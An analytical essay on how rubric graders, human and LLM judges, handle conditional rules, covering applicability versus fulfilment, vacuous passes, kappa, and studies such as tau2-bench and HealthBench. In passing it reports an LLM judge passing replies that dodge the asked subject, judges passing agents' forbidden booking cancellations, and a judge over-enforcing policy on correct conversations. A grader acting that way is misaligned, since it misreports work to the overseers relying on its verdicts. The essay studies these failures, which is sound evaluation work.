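- **Prohibition:** The reply never leaves a user who describes signs of a medical emergency without advice to seek emergency care now.
- **"Unless" clause:** The reply tells the user to seek emergency care now, unless the user describes no signs of a medical emergency.

A reply breaks all three wordings in exactly the same case, when there are signs and it gives no advice. But for the calm reply to sore muscles, the first wording suggests "not applicable", and the second suggests "met", because the reply didn't do what was forbidden. The third sounds like a general duty from which this reply is excused. MONIR would distinguish this case too, because it has an "exempted" state as well as an "out" state. Three annotators who each saw one wording could give the same reply three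 different labels while agreeing on all the facts.

The rule also has a fourth wording, because "if A, then B" is equivalent on the material reading to "if not B, then not A". The rule becomes "If the reply does not tell the user to seek emergency care now, the user describes no signs of a medical emergency." This makes the condition about the reply and the requirement about the user. Nobody would put it on a rubric, because a reply can't change what the user has already written. So for a rule like this one, regardless of where "if" appears, we can identify the condition as the part the reply can't change and the requirement as the part it can. A rubric writer who names each rule's condition explicitly can then use whichever wording reads best.

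A rule with an "otherwise", such as "If the request asks for medical advice, refuse; otherwise answer", covers every request, so it always applies. A grader that mistakes a request about sleep for a request for medical advice will wrongly fault a reply that answers it. This is a false fail if the rule is counted as a whole, even though the grader understood the reply. If the two halves are counted separately, the grader has over-applied "refuse" and under-applied "answer".

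De Finetti's logic handles "if/otherwise" rules badly when a grader treats each one as a single criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mother who promises the beach if it doesn't rain and the cinema if it does. One of the two conditionals must have a false condition, which makes it void, and in de Finetti's system a combination is true only if both parts are true. The promise can be false, if the children end up at home, but it can never be true. A grader using this logic would never mark an "if/otherwise" rule as met. It is better to split the rule into two criteria and leave the void one out of the score.

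### Conditions that depend on the reply

The test of what the reply can change does not help when the reply itself determines whether the condition holds. Under the rule "If markdown is used, headings go no deeper than two levels," a reply in plain paragraphs makes the condition false. (Markdown is a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text.) Unlike the nurse, the reply does nothing wrong by avoiding the condition, and plain text is an acceptable way to comply. Similarly, AgentIF's rule that an output over 100 words must include the keyword "paper" seems fairly paraphrased as "stay under 100 words or include the keyword". The material reading sounds right for rules like these.

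In other cases, a reply can dodge a rule by avoiding the condition that triggers it. Someone who reviewed thirty of a model's grading decisions by hand found an example. The guidelines told the judge to look for false claims about a particular subject, but the reply discussed a different one. The judge noted that the reply had failed to address what the user asked about, then passed it because it made no claims about the right subject.

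The judge seems to have got both facts right. It saw that there were no claims to check, and it did not mistake the reply for a good one. The pass came from a rule of the form "if the reply makes claims about X, they are true", with a convention that lets untested rules pass. The reviewer's own conclusion was that a judge this faithful to the letter of its guidelines understates failures in a consistent direction, so the measured failure rate is a lower limit. That depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose 20 of 100 replies avoid the subject and 8 of the other 80 make a false claim about it:

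- with vacuous passes, the failure rate is 8%
- among replies that made a claim, it is 10%
- if avoiding the subject counts as a failure, it is 28%

The 8% is too low as an estimate of what the 28% measures, but it is the correct share of replies with false claims. The evasive replies should be graded on a separate criterion, whether the reply addresses the subject. Thirty hand-checked verdicts, one of them quoted, are enough to show that a judge can behave this way, but not how often it does.

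Response-side conditions also make the grader's two judgements less independent, because both are based on the same text and a single misreading can make both wrong. If a grader takes asterisks around a word for decoration when they were meant as markdown, it will wrongly decide that the heading rule does not apply. If it mistakes a numbered sentence for a heading, it may misjudge whether the rule applies and then count too many heading levels.

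### When deciding relevance decides the verdict

For some rules, whether the rule applies and whether it was met are not separate questions. "Where appropriate, the reply expresses sympathy" is worded as a conditional, with no criteria for when sympathy is appropriate. If a reply contains no sympathy, deciding that the rule applies is the same as deciding that the reply failed. This can also happen with a clear rule. In prompt C, the grade for the calm reply to "chest tightness" depends entirely on whether the emergency rule applies. But that rule still has a separate requirement, which the urgent reply meets.

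The two kinds of error can't be separated when a single scale sets both the condition and the requirement. For the rule "The reply is as cautious as the situation calls for", suppose the caution a situation needs is scored from 0 to 3. At 0 the rule requires no caution, so a grader might reasonably call it not applicable. Suppose also that a grader always scores situations one step too high. When the right level is 0, it faults a reply with no warnings, which counts as over-application. When the right level is 1, it faults a reply with a suitable mild warning, which counts as a false fail. The grader makes the same mistake both times, and the results are classified differently only because the first situation belongs at zero on the scale.

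No labeling convention will fix this, because there's no separate fact for an annotator to label. The rule needs to be rewritten, for example as a list of situations that call for a warning and what each warning must contain. Until then, a tester would do better to report errors on such rules as a separate group than to divide them between applicability and fulfillment.

### Counting only what the prompt settles

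One way to draw the line is to make applicability depend only on what a grader can check before reading the reply. A rule with a condition about the prompt could still be marked not applicable. A condition about the reply would become part of the requirement. The markdown rule would then read "the reply uses no markdown, or its headings go no deeper than two levels", and a plain-text reply would meet it.

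This convention lets annotators label the condition once per prompt and reuse the label for every reply. If a grader finds an emergency when it sees the urgent reply but not when it sees the calm one, it must be wrong at least once, whichever label is correct. The overconfident reply's explanation that the pain sounds muscular can't affect whether the rule applies, since the grader would have judged the chest pain before reading it. The convention also makes the three wordings of the emergency rule equivalent again.

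This approach accepts the logician's objection for response-side conditions and rejects it for the rest. As a result, replies that avoid a subject would again count as meeting every rule about claims on that subject. The problem is larger for agents, because their own actions bring many rules into play, such as the one about commit summary lines, and a tester can't tell in advance from the task which ones. Most of the contributor rules that Dang and colleagues collected did not apply to the agents' work, and counting the response-side ones among them as passes would inflate the pass rate, as in the 91% example. A tester can avoid this by recording whether a response-side condition held in a separate field and leaving it out of the applicability errors.

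Under the convention, a grader also knows where to look for the answer, but may not find it there. The condition for prompt C concerns the prompt, and "chest tightness" does not settle whether it holds. Three-valued logics disagree about this case. On de Finetti's table, an undecided condition makes the whole conditional void, so both replies to prompt C would get "not applicable". On a table that William Cooper and John Cantwell proposed independently, an undecided condition is treated like a true one, so the urgent reply would meet the rule and the calm one would break it. Baratgin and colleagues describe the same disagreement using a chip that is certainly not black but may or may not be square. Some theorists would call "if it is square, it is black" false of that chip, while de Finetti would call it void.

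Égré and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's answers fitted de Finetti's table better than its competitors. For a medical assistant, though, the cautious table seems the better choice, because missing a heart attack does so much more harm than an unnecessary trip to hospital. MONIR allows either policy by separating "pending" rules, with no evidence for or against the condition, from "contested" ones, with evidence on both sides, and it can still issue a contested rule. Whoever writes the emergency rule has to say which policy applies to unclear symptoms. Otherwise, two graders could agree about every word of prompt C and still return different verdicts.

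## Whether graders agree less about relevance than about fulfillment

The condition in Prompt C is unclear by design, so the prompt is weak evidence that graders generally disagree more about conditions than about requirements. The rule "If the user names a medicine, the reply explains its risks adequately" has the opposite pattern, because anyone can see whether the user named a medicine but graders will disagree about what counts as adequate. Finding out which pattern is more common requires measurement, and the result depends partly on the statistic used.

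### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Suppose two graders read 100 user messages and decide for each whether the emergency rule applies. Each flags 10 messages, with 5 in common. The graders agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flagged, so their raw agreement is 90%.

Two graders who never read the messages would also agree quite often. If each flagged 10 messages at random, both would flag a given message 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and neither would flag it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the graders get from this chance level toward perfect agreement:

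κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the emergency rule, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

Now suppose the graders answer a balanced question, such as whether each reply met a rule that about half of the replies meet. Each grader says yes to 50 items, and 45 of these are the same. Raw agreement is again 90%, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa is 0.80. The graders disagree on 10 items in both cases, but random answers would produce 18 disagreements on the rare rule and 50 on the balanced question. The improvement on chance is therefore much larger for the balanced question.

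The lower figure reflects a problem that would matter to a hospital relying on either grader: when one flags a message as an emergency, the other flags it only half the time. But kappa is a poor way to compare how hard two questions are when the answers to one are more lopsided. The table shows this for two pairs of graders. One pair has 90% raw agreement however lopsided the answers are. In the other, each grader is right on 95% of items, whatever the correct answer is, and the two make their mistakes independently.

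| Share of items to which the rule applies | Kappa at 90% raw agreement | Kappa if each grader is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 1 in 7 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 1 in 20 | −0.05 | 0.45 |

The graders in the last column are equally skilled in every row, and their raw agreement is always 90.5%. AgentIF's conditional rules apply roughly one time in seven, by the earlier estimate. At that rate, these graders would get a kappa of 0.68 on whether a rule applies and 0.81 on whether a reply met it, if about half the replies did. Comparing the two kappas would suggest that relevance (the word several studies use for whether a rule or value applies) is harder to judge, although the graders find both questions equally easy. If nearly every reply complies, the fulfillment judgments are lopsided instead, and their kappa falls.

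Kappa can also be low for real labels on which graders mostly agree. Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, had five language models sort 6,675 prompts into requests for malicious software and requests for harmful knowledge. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.767 overall. In four of the eight source collections, more than 99% of the prompts fell into one category. Kappa for those four was close to zero or slightly negative, although average agreement per prompt ranged from 85.0% to 98.9%.

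Some researchers correct for chance with Gwet's AC1 instead, which replaces *p*ₑ with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers. For the emergency rule this gives 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / 0.82, or 0.88. For the balanced question AC1 is 0.80. Agreement is therefore lower on the emergency rule than on the balanced question by kappa, higher by AC1, and the same by raw agreement. A claim that graders agree less about relevance needs support from more than one of these measures.

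### Fulfillment agreement covers only some of the items

A grader that answers "not applicable" gives no verdict on whether the requirement was met. Testers can therefore compare two graders' fulfillment verdicts only on items where both marked the rule as applicable, and these are usually the items with the clearest conditions.

Suppose that 40 of 100 messages clearly describe an emergency, 40 clearly don't, and 20 are doubtful, like prompt C. The graders agree about the condition on all 80 clear messages. Each grader flags half of the doubtful ones at random, so both flag 5, neither flags 5, and they split on 10. They therefore agree about the condition on 90% of the messages. Suppose also that they would agree about the requirement on 95% of the clear emergencies but only 60% of the doubtful messages. The tester can compare requirement verdicts only on the 45 messages that both graders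 flagged, which are the 40 clear emergencies and 5 doubtful messages. The graders agree on 38 of the clear emergencies and 3 of the doubtful messages, or 91% of the 45.

If both graders had judged fulfillment for all 60 messages that were at least possibly emergencies, they would have agreed on 50, or 83%. Relevance and fulfillment look about equally easy to judge in the published figures (90% and 91% agreement) because most of the difficult fulfillment cases are missing.

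The size of this selection effect depends on whether replies that leave doubt about whether a rule applies also tend to leave doubt about whether it was met. The two kinds of doubt may not go together for the emergency rule, since "seek emergency care now" is as easy to find in a reply to prompt C as in a reply to prompt A. In that case, the selection only makes the sample smaller. For a rule about giving enough warning of a danger, a vague message could easily make it harder to judge both whether the rule applies and whether it was met.

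The selection can also happen before grading starts. When a dataset tags each scenario with the values that matter in it, or when annotators remove irrelevant checklist items, as they did for *IF-RewardBench*, graders never see most of the cases where they might have disagreed about relevance.

### Studies that ask both questions

Ideally, a study would have the same graders judge both relevance and fulfillment for the same items, and report agreement on each with the same statistic. Research on human values comes closest, because it often separates whether a value matters in a situation from whether an action respects it. The parallel with rules is loose but useful, since a value that doesn't matter in a situation is like a rule whose condition doesn't hold.

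*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to list the values, rights and duties that bear on 31,000 everyday situations, and to state whether each one supports the action, opposes it or could do either. When someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, for example, honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it. Three crowdworkers then checked entries from a tenth of the dataset. All three marked 91% of the entries as good and accepted 87% of GPT-4's judgments about whether an entry supports or opposes the action or could do either.

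On these figures, people agree slightly more about relevance than about direction, contrary to the claim. But "good" covered an entry's quality as well as its relevance, and the crowdworkers were approving answers that GPT-4 had already given, which is easier than finding them. Unanimous rejection would also count as agreement, so 91% and 87% are minimum figures. GPT-4 had also considered all the entries relevant, and the rate of agreement might have been different for obviously irrelevant values.

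Sorensen and colleagues also trained five models of different sizes on the data. These results favor the claim, because the largest model did better than the smallest on direction but not on relevance. People accepted 72.3% of the directions given by the smallest model and 92.6% of those given by the largest. To test relevance, the researchers asked 18 people about each of 700 values, rights and duties and compared the share who called it relevant with each model's relevance score. The correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.31 across the five models and was lowest for the largest.

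The training data probably explain some of this. The models learned relevance by distinguishing values GPT-4 had listed for a situation from values borrowed from other situations. Borrowed values are often absurd in their new setting, so the models got little practice with borderline cases. If nearly all of the 700 items were relevant, there was also little variation for the scores to match, which would lower the correlation much as a rare category lowers kappa. A correlation of 0.3 can't be converted into a figure comparable with a 92.6% acceptance rate.

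The agreement figures in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* are even harder to compare. Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) trained one model to detect whether a Reddit post expresses a value, such as tradition or security, and another to detect whether the post is for or against it. To check relevance, three annotators ranked sets of three posts by how closely they related to a value. Their rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. To check direction, two annotators labeled 200 posts as positive, negative or "neutral/unrelated", and their kappa was 0.47.

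The correlation of 0.63 does not show that relevance was easier to judge. Each set contained one post that the model confidently linked to the value, one that it was unsure about and one that it confidently considered unrelated, and people can usually order items that far apart. They also did not have to decide how related a post must be to count as relevant, as a grader answering a yes-or-no question does. With three items, swapping two neighbors in the order lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so 0.63 is not especially high.

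The direction check also depended on selection, because Borenstein and colleagues used only posts that the model confidently linked to a value. They did this because a random post rarely expresses any of the ten. If one annotator called a post "unrelated" and the other called it positive, the study counted their disagreement about relevance as one about direction. A closer comparison is the earlier annotation effort that Borenstein and colleagues cite, in which annotators marked only which values an argument appealed to. Their agreement was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. That is about the same as 0.47, though the annotators and texts were different.

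*VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison, but a very small one. The paper develops a way to make models follow an organization's values, such as confidentiality or innovation. To check the materials, two annotators read 20 workplace scenarios, each written by a language model to center on one value, and judged whether that value was relevant to the central decision. One said yes to 17 and the other to 16. They agreed on 15 of the 20 (75%) and disagreed on the scenarios about competence, leadership, reliability, transparency and proactivity.

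In a separate check, two annotators judged whether a model's response complied with a value, violated it or left it unclear, for 248 pairs of a scenario and a value. They agreed on 76.6%, with a kappa of 0.25. Mittal and colleagues don't report a kappa for relevance, but it can be calculated from their counts. Two people who say yes 85% and 80% of the time agree by chance on 71% of items. The observed agreement was 75%, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.71) / 0.29, or about 0.14.

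Raw agreement is therefore almost identical on the two questions, and kappa is lower for relevance. With 20 items, though, the kappa is nearly meaningless. If one annotator had changed one answer to remove one of the five disagreements, kappa would have risen to 0.22 or 0.38, depending on which answer changed. The 75% agreement rate is compatible with a true rate from about 53% to 89%. Each scenario was also meant to involve its value, so there were few clear "no" cases to agree on. The compliance check has a selection problem too, because the annotators judged only the values that the dataset had tagged as relevant.

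### Conditional rules in RubricEval

If relevance were much harder to judge than fulfillment, language-model graders should make more mistakes on conditional rules, where they have to judge both. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to check this. Each of its 3,486 cases has an instruction, a reply and one criterion, and the grader must decide whether the reply satisfies the criterion. The criteria come from existing benchmarks, and people wrote or checked all of them. The replies come from open models and contain no planted mistakes.

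Language models produced the reference labels. Four strong models graded each reply on its whole checklist, and Pan and colleagues discarded the criteria on which all four agreed. The four models then judged the disputed criteria one at a time. If they agreed, the case went into the "easy" part of the test (2,034 cases). If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, the meta-judges, read the arguments and gave their own verdicts. Cases on which the meta-judges agreed went into the "hard" part (1,452 cases), and Pan and colleagues dropped the rest.

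They then sorted the criteria into 13 types, including "conditional logic". The table gives the accuracy of four graders on all criteria, on conditional logic and, for comparison, on two types that were difficult for several of them.

| Grader | All criteria | Conditional logic | Task completion | Role and persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.5% | 78.0% | 73.5% | 71.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.2% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 81.6% |
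| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 71.8% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| o3-mini | 81.4% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 77.6% |

Two graders did slightly better on conditional logic than overall, and two did slightly worse. The largest of these differences is 1.4 points, while o3-mini's accuracy on task completion is 9 points below its overall accuracy. If conditions were a major source of error, the graders would probably have done noticeably worse on conditional logic.

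The result is weaker evidence than it looks, mainly because Pan and colleagues discarded the criteria on which all four models agreed. This removed the easy cases of every type, so the test can't show whether graders dispute one type more often than another. Suppose, for illustration, that graders dispute 10% of plain criteria and 30% of conditional ones, get 78% of the disputed ones right in both groups, and make no mistakes on the rest. Their error rate is then 2.2% on plain criteria and 6.6% on conditional ones, but in a test made only of disputed cases they score 78% on both.

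The later filter removes cases at the other end of the scale, those on which two meta-judges disagree. An unclear condition like the one in prompt C might cause such a disagreement. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have removed some hard cases.

The verdicts are also only "satisfied" or "not satisfied", so a grader can misjudge the condition and still give the correct verdict. Some criteria of this type may not test relevance at all, since an "if/otherwise" instruction always applies. Two people checked 160 of the labels and agreed with 85.0% of them, so a difference of about a point between columns means little.

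The same test gave mixed results for "compositional" instructions, which contain conditional branches, chains of steps or several requirements joined together. On the hard cases, gpt-oss-120b had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on satisfied and on unsatisfied criteria) of 61.8% for these instructions and 75.9% overall. Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.4% on them and 79.9% overall. gpt-oss-120b's lower score may have nothing to do with conditional branches, since the group also includes chains and joined requirements.

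### Policy compliance on tau2-bench

Company policies are full of conditional rules, and on these both people and models do badly. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied 2,160 conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline and retail customers and can change their bookings and orders. Two people, Im and a colleague, labeled 120 of the conversations on three yes-or-no questions:

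| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84.2% | 0.69 |
| Did it make the right decision about changing data? | 75.0% | 0.48 |
| Did it comply with the policy? | 65.0% | 0.32 |

Annotators agreed least about policy compliance, possibly because they differed over which policy clauses applied. But the other two questions also depend on what the policy allows, since an agent that refuses a forbidden request has handled it correctly. Im's guidelines told the annotators to check what the policy permits and whether its preconditions hold, and then to compare the agent's actions with that. The annotators recorded only their final answers, so we can't tell at which step they disagreed.

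The annotators then met and agreed that an agent that broke the policy but put things right before the end of the conversation should count as compliant. This settled what compliance means but did not change when the rules apply. When they independently labeled the policy question again, they agreed on 89 of the 120 conversations instead of 78, which suggests that part of the disagreement was about the requirement.

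Kappa nevertheless fell from 0.317 to 0.306. Both annotators now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%. But AC1 rose from 0.32 to 0.60 over the same two rounds.

Im then compared automatic evaluators with the final human labels, weighting the 120 conversations to represent all 2,160. On policy compliance, none did better than a rule that answers "compliant" every time, which matched the human labels 68.8% of the time:

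- a language-model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, matched them 67.2% of the time
- the same judge with the policy document matched them 67.1% of the time
- the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, matched them 65.3% of the time
- a simple program that checks whether the agent changed data when it should have matched them 59.5% of the time

The differences between the four evaluators were within the margin of error, so the ranking isn't meaningful. The "always compliant" rule scores well only because most of the conversations comply, and its kappa would be zero. A useful judge should still beat it, and the same benchmark scoring clearly beat the equivalent rule on whether the agent handled the request correctly (81.8% against 56.8%).

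Graders can also agree with each other and be wrong. When GPT-4.1 mini judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed all 11 conversations in which the annotators found that the agent had made a forbidden change, such as canceling a reservation against policy. It may have overlooked the restriction, which is an applicability error, or considered it and judged the agent's conduct acceptable.

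A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of those 11 conversations without the policy document and none with it. But with the document it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered entirely correct, compared with 11 without it. The judge could be enforcing rules in cases they don't cover, or applying the right rules too strictly. The tau2-bench results show that graders struggle with policies, but not which of these errors is responsible.

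### How far the claim holds

The claim that graders agree less about relevance than about fulfillment is safest as a prediction about kappa. When rules rarely apply, as seems to be the case for an agent's standing instructions, graders who are equally good at both questions will get a lower kappa for relevance unless their fulfillment verdicts are just as uneven. The two kappas alone are therefore weak evidence of which question is harder. Interpreting them also requires the raw agreement, the share of each verdict and the number of items on which the graders judged fulfillment.

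Relevance has not been shown to be harder to judge than fulfillment. The raw figures from *VIAS* are almost equal, the human figures from *Value Kaleidoscope* are slightly better for relevance, and RubricEval finds nothing special about conditional rules. None of these results is precise enough to rule out a moderate difference in either direction, and the selection effect may have made fulfillment look easier than it is. The studies of both judgements mostly measure agreement between people. Language models may behave differently, as the flat relevance correlations of Sorensen and colleagues' models suggest.

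The strongest evidence that relevance is harder to judge concerns errors rather than agreement. Most of the missed violations reviewed in *CompliBench* came from GPT-5 choosing the wrong guideline or workflow step. But the judge had to pick one guideline from many, which is a much harder relevance judgement than deciding whether a user has named a medicine.

The claim that graders agree less about relevance than about fulfillment is probably false of conditional rules in general, but it may well be true of some kinds. When the condition is explicit and the grader can check it in the prompt, there is little reason to expect more disagreement about relevance. When the condition is vague, or the grader has to find the right rule among dozens, relevance could easily be harder to judge than fulfillment.

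## Why relevance can be harder to judge

Graders may disagree about whether a rule applies because they mean different things by a word such as "emergency" or because the user left out a detail that matters. The first problem calls for a definition and the second for more detail, and neither remedy helps with the other problem.

Prompt C shows how these two problems interact. Suppose graders who read "chest tightness" estimate how likely an emergency is and apply the rule if the likelihood passes some threshold. Two graders both estimate 15%, but one applies the rule above 10% and the other only above 30%, so they disagree about whether the rule applies even though they agree about the patient. If the user adds that the pain spread to his left arm an hour ago, both estimates rise above both thresholds, and the graders agree that the rule applies without resolving which threshold is right.

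### A missing fact

The best evidence on missing facts comes from HealthBench, the set of clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalyzed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether a reply met a criterion. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply to one conversation, graded on one criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

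The rate varied by subject but stayed between 19% and 30% in all seven groups of cases. It was highest for context seeking (30.0%), which concerns whether a reply should ask for more information, followed by emergency referrals (25.8%). It was lowest for hedging (19.2%), which concerns how a reply handles uncertainty.

In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The tags cover 8,526 of the cases:

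| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Share in dispute | Odds of dispute, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Some missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds are the number of disputed cases for each undisputed one. A dispute rate of 28.0% gives odds of 28 to 72, or 0.39, and a rate of 13.2% gives 0.15, so the first odds are about 2.55 times the second. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

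Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect on how often physicians disagreed, possibly because physicians who know the science is unsettled can agree that a good reply should say so. But when the patient has left something out, each physician may assume different details. Missing context was also associated with more disagreement in a second set of tags, on 3,230 cases. Physicians disagreed in 35.3% of cases where the prompt gave too little context and 25.8% where it gave enough.

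This supports the missing-fact explanation only indirectly, because the physicians never said whether a criterion applied. Missing information can also make it harder to judge whether a reply met a criterion. If a reply to prompt C asks one question about the pain, two physicians could agree that the reply should seek more context but disagree about whether one question is enough.

The 2.55 may also apply to only one kind of criterion. The tagged cases have a combined dispute rate of 19.2%, exactly the rate for hedging, which suggests that they all come from that group. The raw rates alone also give 2.55, so the figure is not adjusted for differences between the criteria physicians applied to the three kinds of prompt.

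The tag also predicts disagreement poorly in any single case. Physicians were unanimous on 72% of the cases with missing or ambiguous information and split on 13% of the cases without any uncertainty, so the tag explains only about 3% of the variation in whether they disagreed. Still, if missing information caused the whole difference in rates, supplying it would cut the disputes in the first group from about 1,640 to 1,130, or by nearly a third.

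Some of the remaining disagreement may be chance. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in the grades to physicians' general strictness and 15.8% to the criterion. The other 81.8% comes from the particular case or a physician's judgement on the day. HealthBench's data can't separate the two because no physician graded the same case twice. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who looked again at borderline samples repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

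A better test would be to give graders the missing information and see whether they still disagree. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) describes an experiment of this type. Evaluators compared replies to underspecified queries with and without added context, written as follow-up questions and answers. The context raised agreement between evaluators by 3 to 10 percentage points. Because the evaluators were choosing the better of two replies, the result shows that missing context causes disagreement, but not that the disagreement is about relevance. If graders who learned the missing fact about prompt C still disagreed about the emergency rule as often as before, the explanation would be wrong for that rule.

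### Open-ended words

Graders can have every fact and still disagree about whether a rule applies. Suppose a rule covers medical emergencies, and a user reports a cut on his hand that stopped bleeding after ten minutes but gapes slightly. Asking him more questions may not help, because the graders disagree about whether "medical emergency" means a danger to life or anything that needs treatment today.

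*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares the people who label model outputs with judges, drawing on the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Ronald Dworkin. On Dworkin's account, a rule either applies or doesn't, while a principle has a weight that a judge must balance against others. The emergency rule is written as a rule, but whether something is an emergency is a matter of degree. Courts can narrow the meaning of such words over time, because earlier decisions guide later ones. Annotators usually work from limited instructions, and one who decides that a gaping cut isn't an emergency may leave no guidance for the next.

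HealthBench provides some evidence that wording matters. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify each criterion as factual, procedural or normative (requiring a value judgement). Physicians disagreed more on criteria that more of the models called normative. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of models calling a criterion normative was associated with about 22% higher odds of disagreement, while the criterion's length had no clear effect. This measure explains only 1.2% of the variation, and it is rough, because the models differed in how many criteria they classified as normative, from 71% to 91%.

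A further check suggests that physicians interpret particular criteria in their own ways. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for this in their analysis, the criterion's 15.8% share of the variation split in half. That would put the share for personal interpretation at roughly 8%, about three times the share for general strictness. A physician who is strict about one criterion may therefore be lenient about another, as one would expect if the wording left room for interpretation. But both results concern whole criteria, so the open-ended word could be in the condition or the requirement.

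The remedy is easier to see for requirements. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a criterion that required a poem to avoid alliteration. The grader failed a poem for the phrase "his heart". After the rubric writers specified that they meant the poetic device, the repetition of stressed initial consonant sounds, the grader's verdicts matched theirs. A rubric writer could define "emergency" similarly, for instance by listing symptoms, but this is one anecdote, and the criterion had no condition determining when it applied.

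*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a method for auditing and repairing rubrics, checks a criterion's scope separately. Three language models vote on whether the criterion has "unambiguous scope", meaning that its text clearly limits when it applies. One of the method's seven kinds of edit, an "applicability gate", adds a condition to the criterion stating when it applies.

After a round of repairs, replies designed to fool the grader earned high scores less often (36.0%, down from 46.4%), but agreement between graders fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519 on Krippendorff's alpha. These results give no sign that clearer scope helps graders agree, but they aren't a fair test of it, because the repairs were meant to stop deceptive replies and could include any of the seven kinds of edit.

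### Purpose and unwritten conventions

A rule's wording can be clear and still cover the wrong cases. Suppose a rule applies when a user describes signs of a medical emergency. A grader who goes by the wording would apply it to a novelist who asks how a character with crushing chest pain would speak, but not to a user who swallowed a bottle of painkillers an hour ago and feels fine. A grader who goes by the rule's purpose would do the reverse. Both graders are consistent, know the facts and understand the words.

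Mehta and colleagues give an example of a literal reading that leads to a bad rubric. The user wants to get better at Spanish, but the same message contains a fluent summary of a Spanish-language article on economics. Anyone who takes the request literally will write criteria that reward beginners' vocabulary lists. Their rubric writers therefore restate what the user wants, and why, before writing any criteria. This is sensible, but a grader who receives only the finished criterion never sees the restatement.

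Human raters often share background of this kind that the criterion leaves out. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested how much this might matter for automatic graders. They compared three language-model graders with two "decision models", Jev and the Decider, which return probabilities over a fixed set of answers and write no text. All five graded 5,003 items from seven public benchmarks that already had human grades. The graders all read the same criterion texts, while the human raters had worked from each benchmark's own instructions.

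On all seven sets of items with graded scales, the automatic graders agreed with one another more than with the human raters. When Jev was confidently wrong on these sets, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions that are missing from the text of the criteria.

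The clearest example is essay grading. The grammar scale runs from errors "throughout" through "many" and "some" to few or none. The raters had trained on essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, so they knew how many errors count as "many" for that group. Their grammar scores matched each other 50.4% of the time, while Jev and the language models matched the raters' combined score only 0.4% to 19.0% of the time, usually because they scored too low. On cohesion, where the scale names visible features such as transitional words, Jev and the language models matched the combined score 35.8% to 44.6% of the time, close to the 45.3% agreement between raters.

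Two other examples bear on relevance. In the first, a chatbot's reply is supposed to make good use of a fact supplied with the conversation, but three of the sampled conversations supplied no fact. The raters marked all 18 replies to those conversations as met, a vacuous pass that the criterion text does not mention. Jev marked 16 of them unmet, and each language model marked 12 or 13 unmet. Gemini's explanation for one of these verdicts was that there was no fact to use, so the reply had not used one. Gemini had correctly recognized that the condition failed, so the disagreement was only over which verdict to give in that case.

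A rubric can settle that dispute by stating how to grade a criterion that doesn't apply. In *SCRIBE* (2025), which concerns answers to students' questions, raters judge "actionability" by whether the answer provides clear steps to take. If the question is purely informational and no action is relevant, the rubric has them answer "YES". That may not be the best convention, but graders who read it have no reason to disagree about such questions.

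The second example is a criterion for whole conversations: "The system is able to recover from errors that it makes." It contains no "if", but it applies only when the system has made an error. Five crowdworkers rated each of 25 conversations, and they answered N/A in 29 of the 125 ratings, mostly with a note that there had been no error. In 15 of the conversations, some workers answered N/A while others gave an ordinary rating, and no conversation received N/A from all five. The counts imply that two workers agreed on whether the criterion applied roughly 72% of the time, which gives a chance-corrected agreement score of about 0.2.

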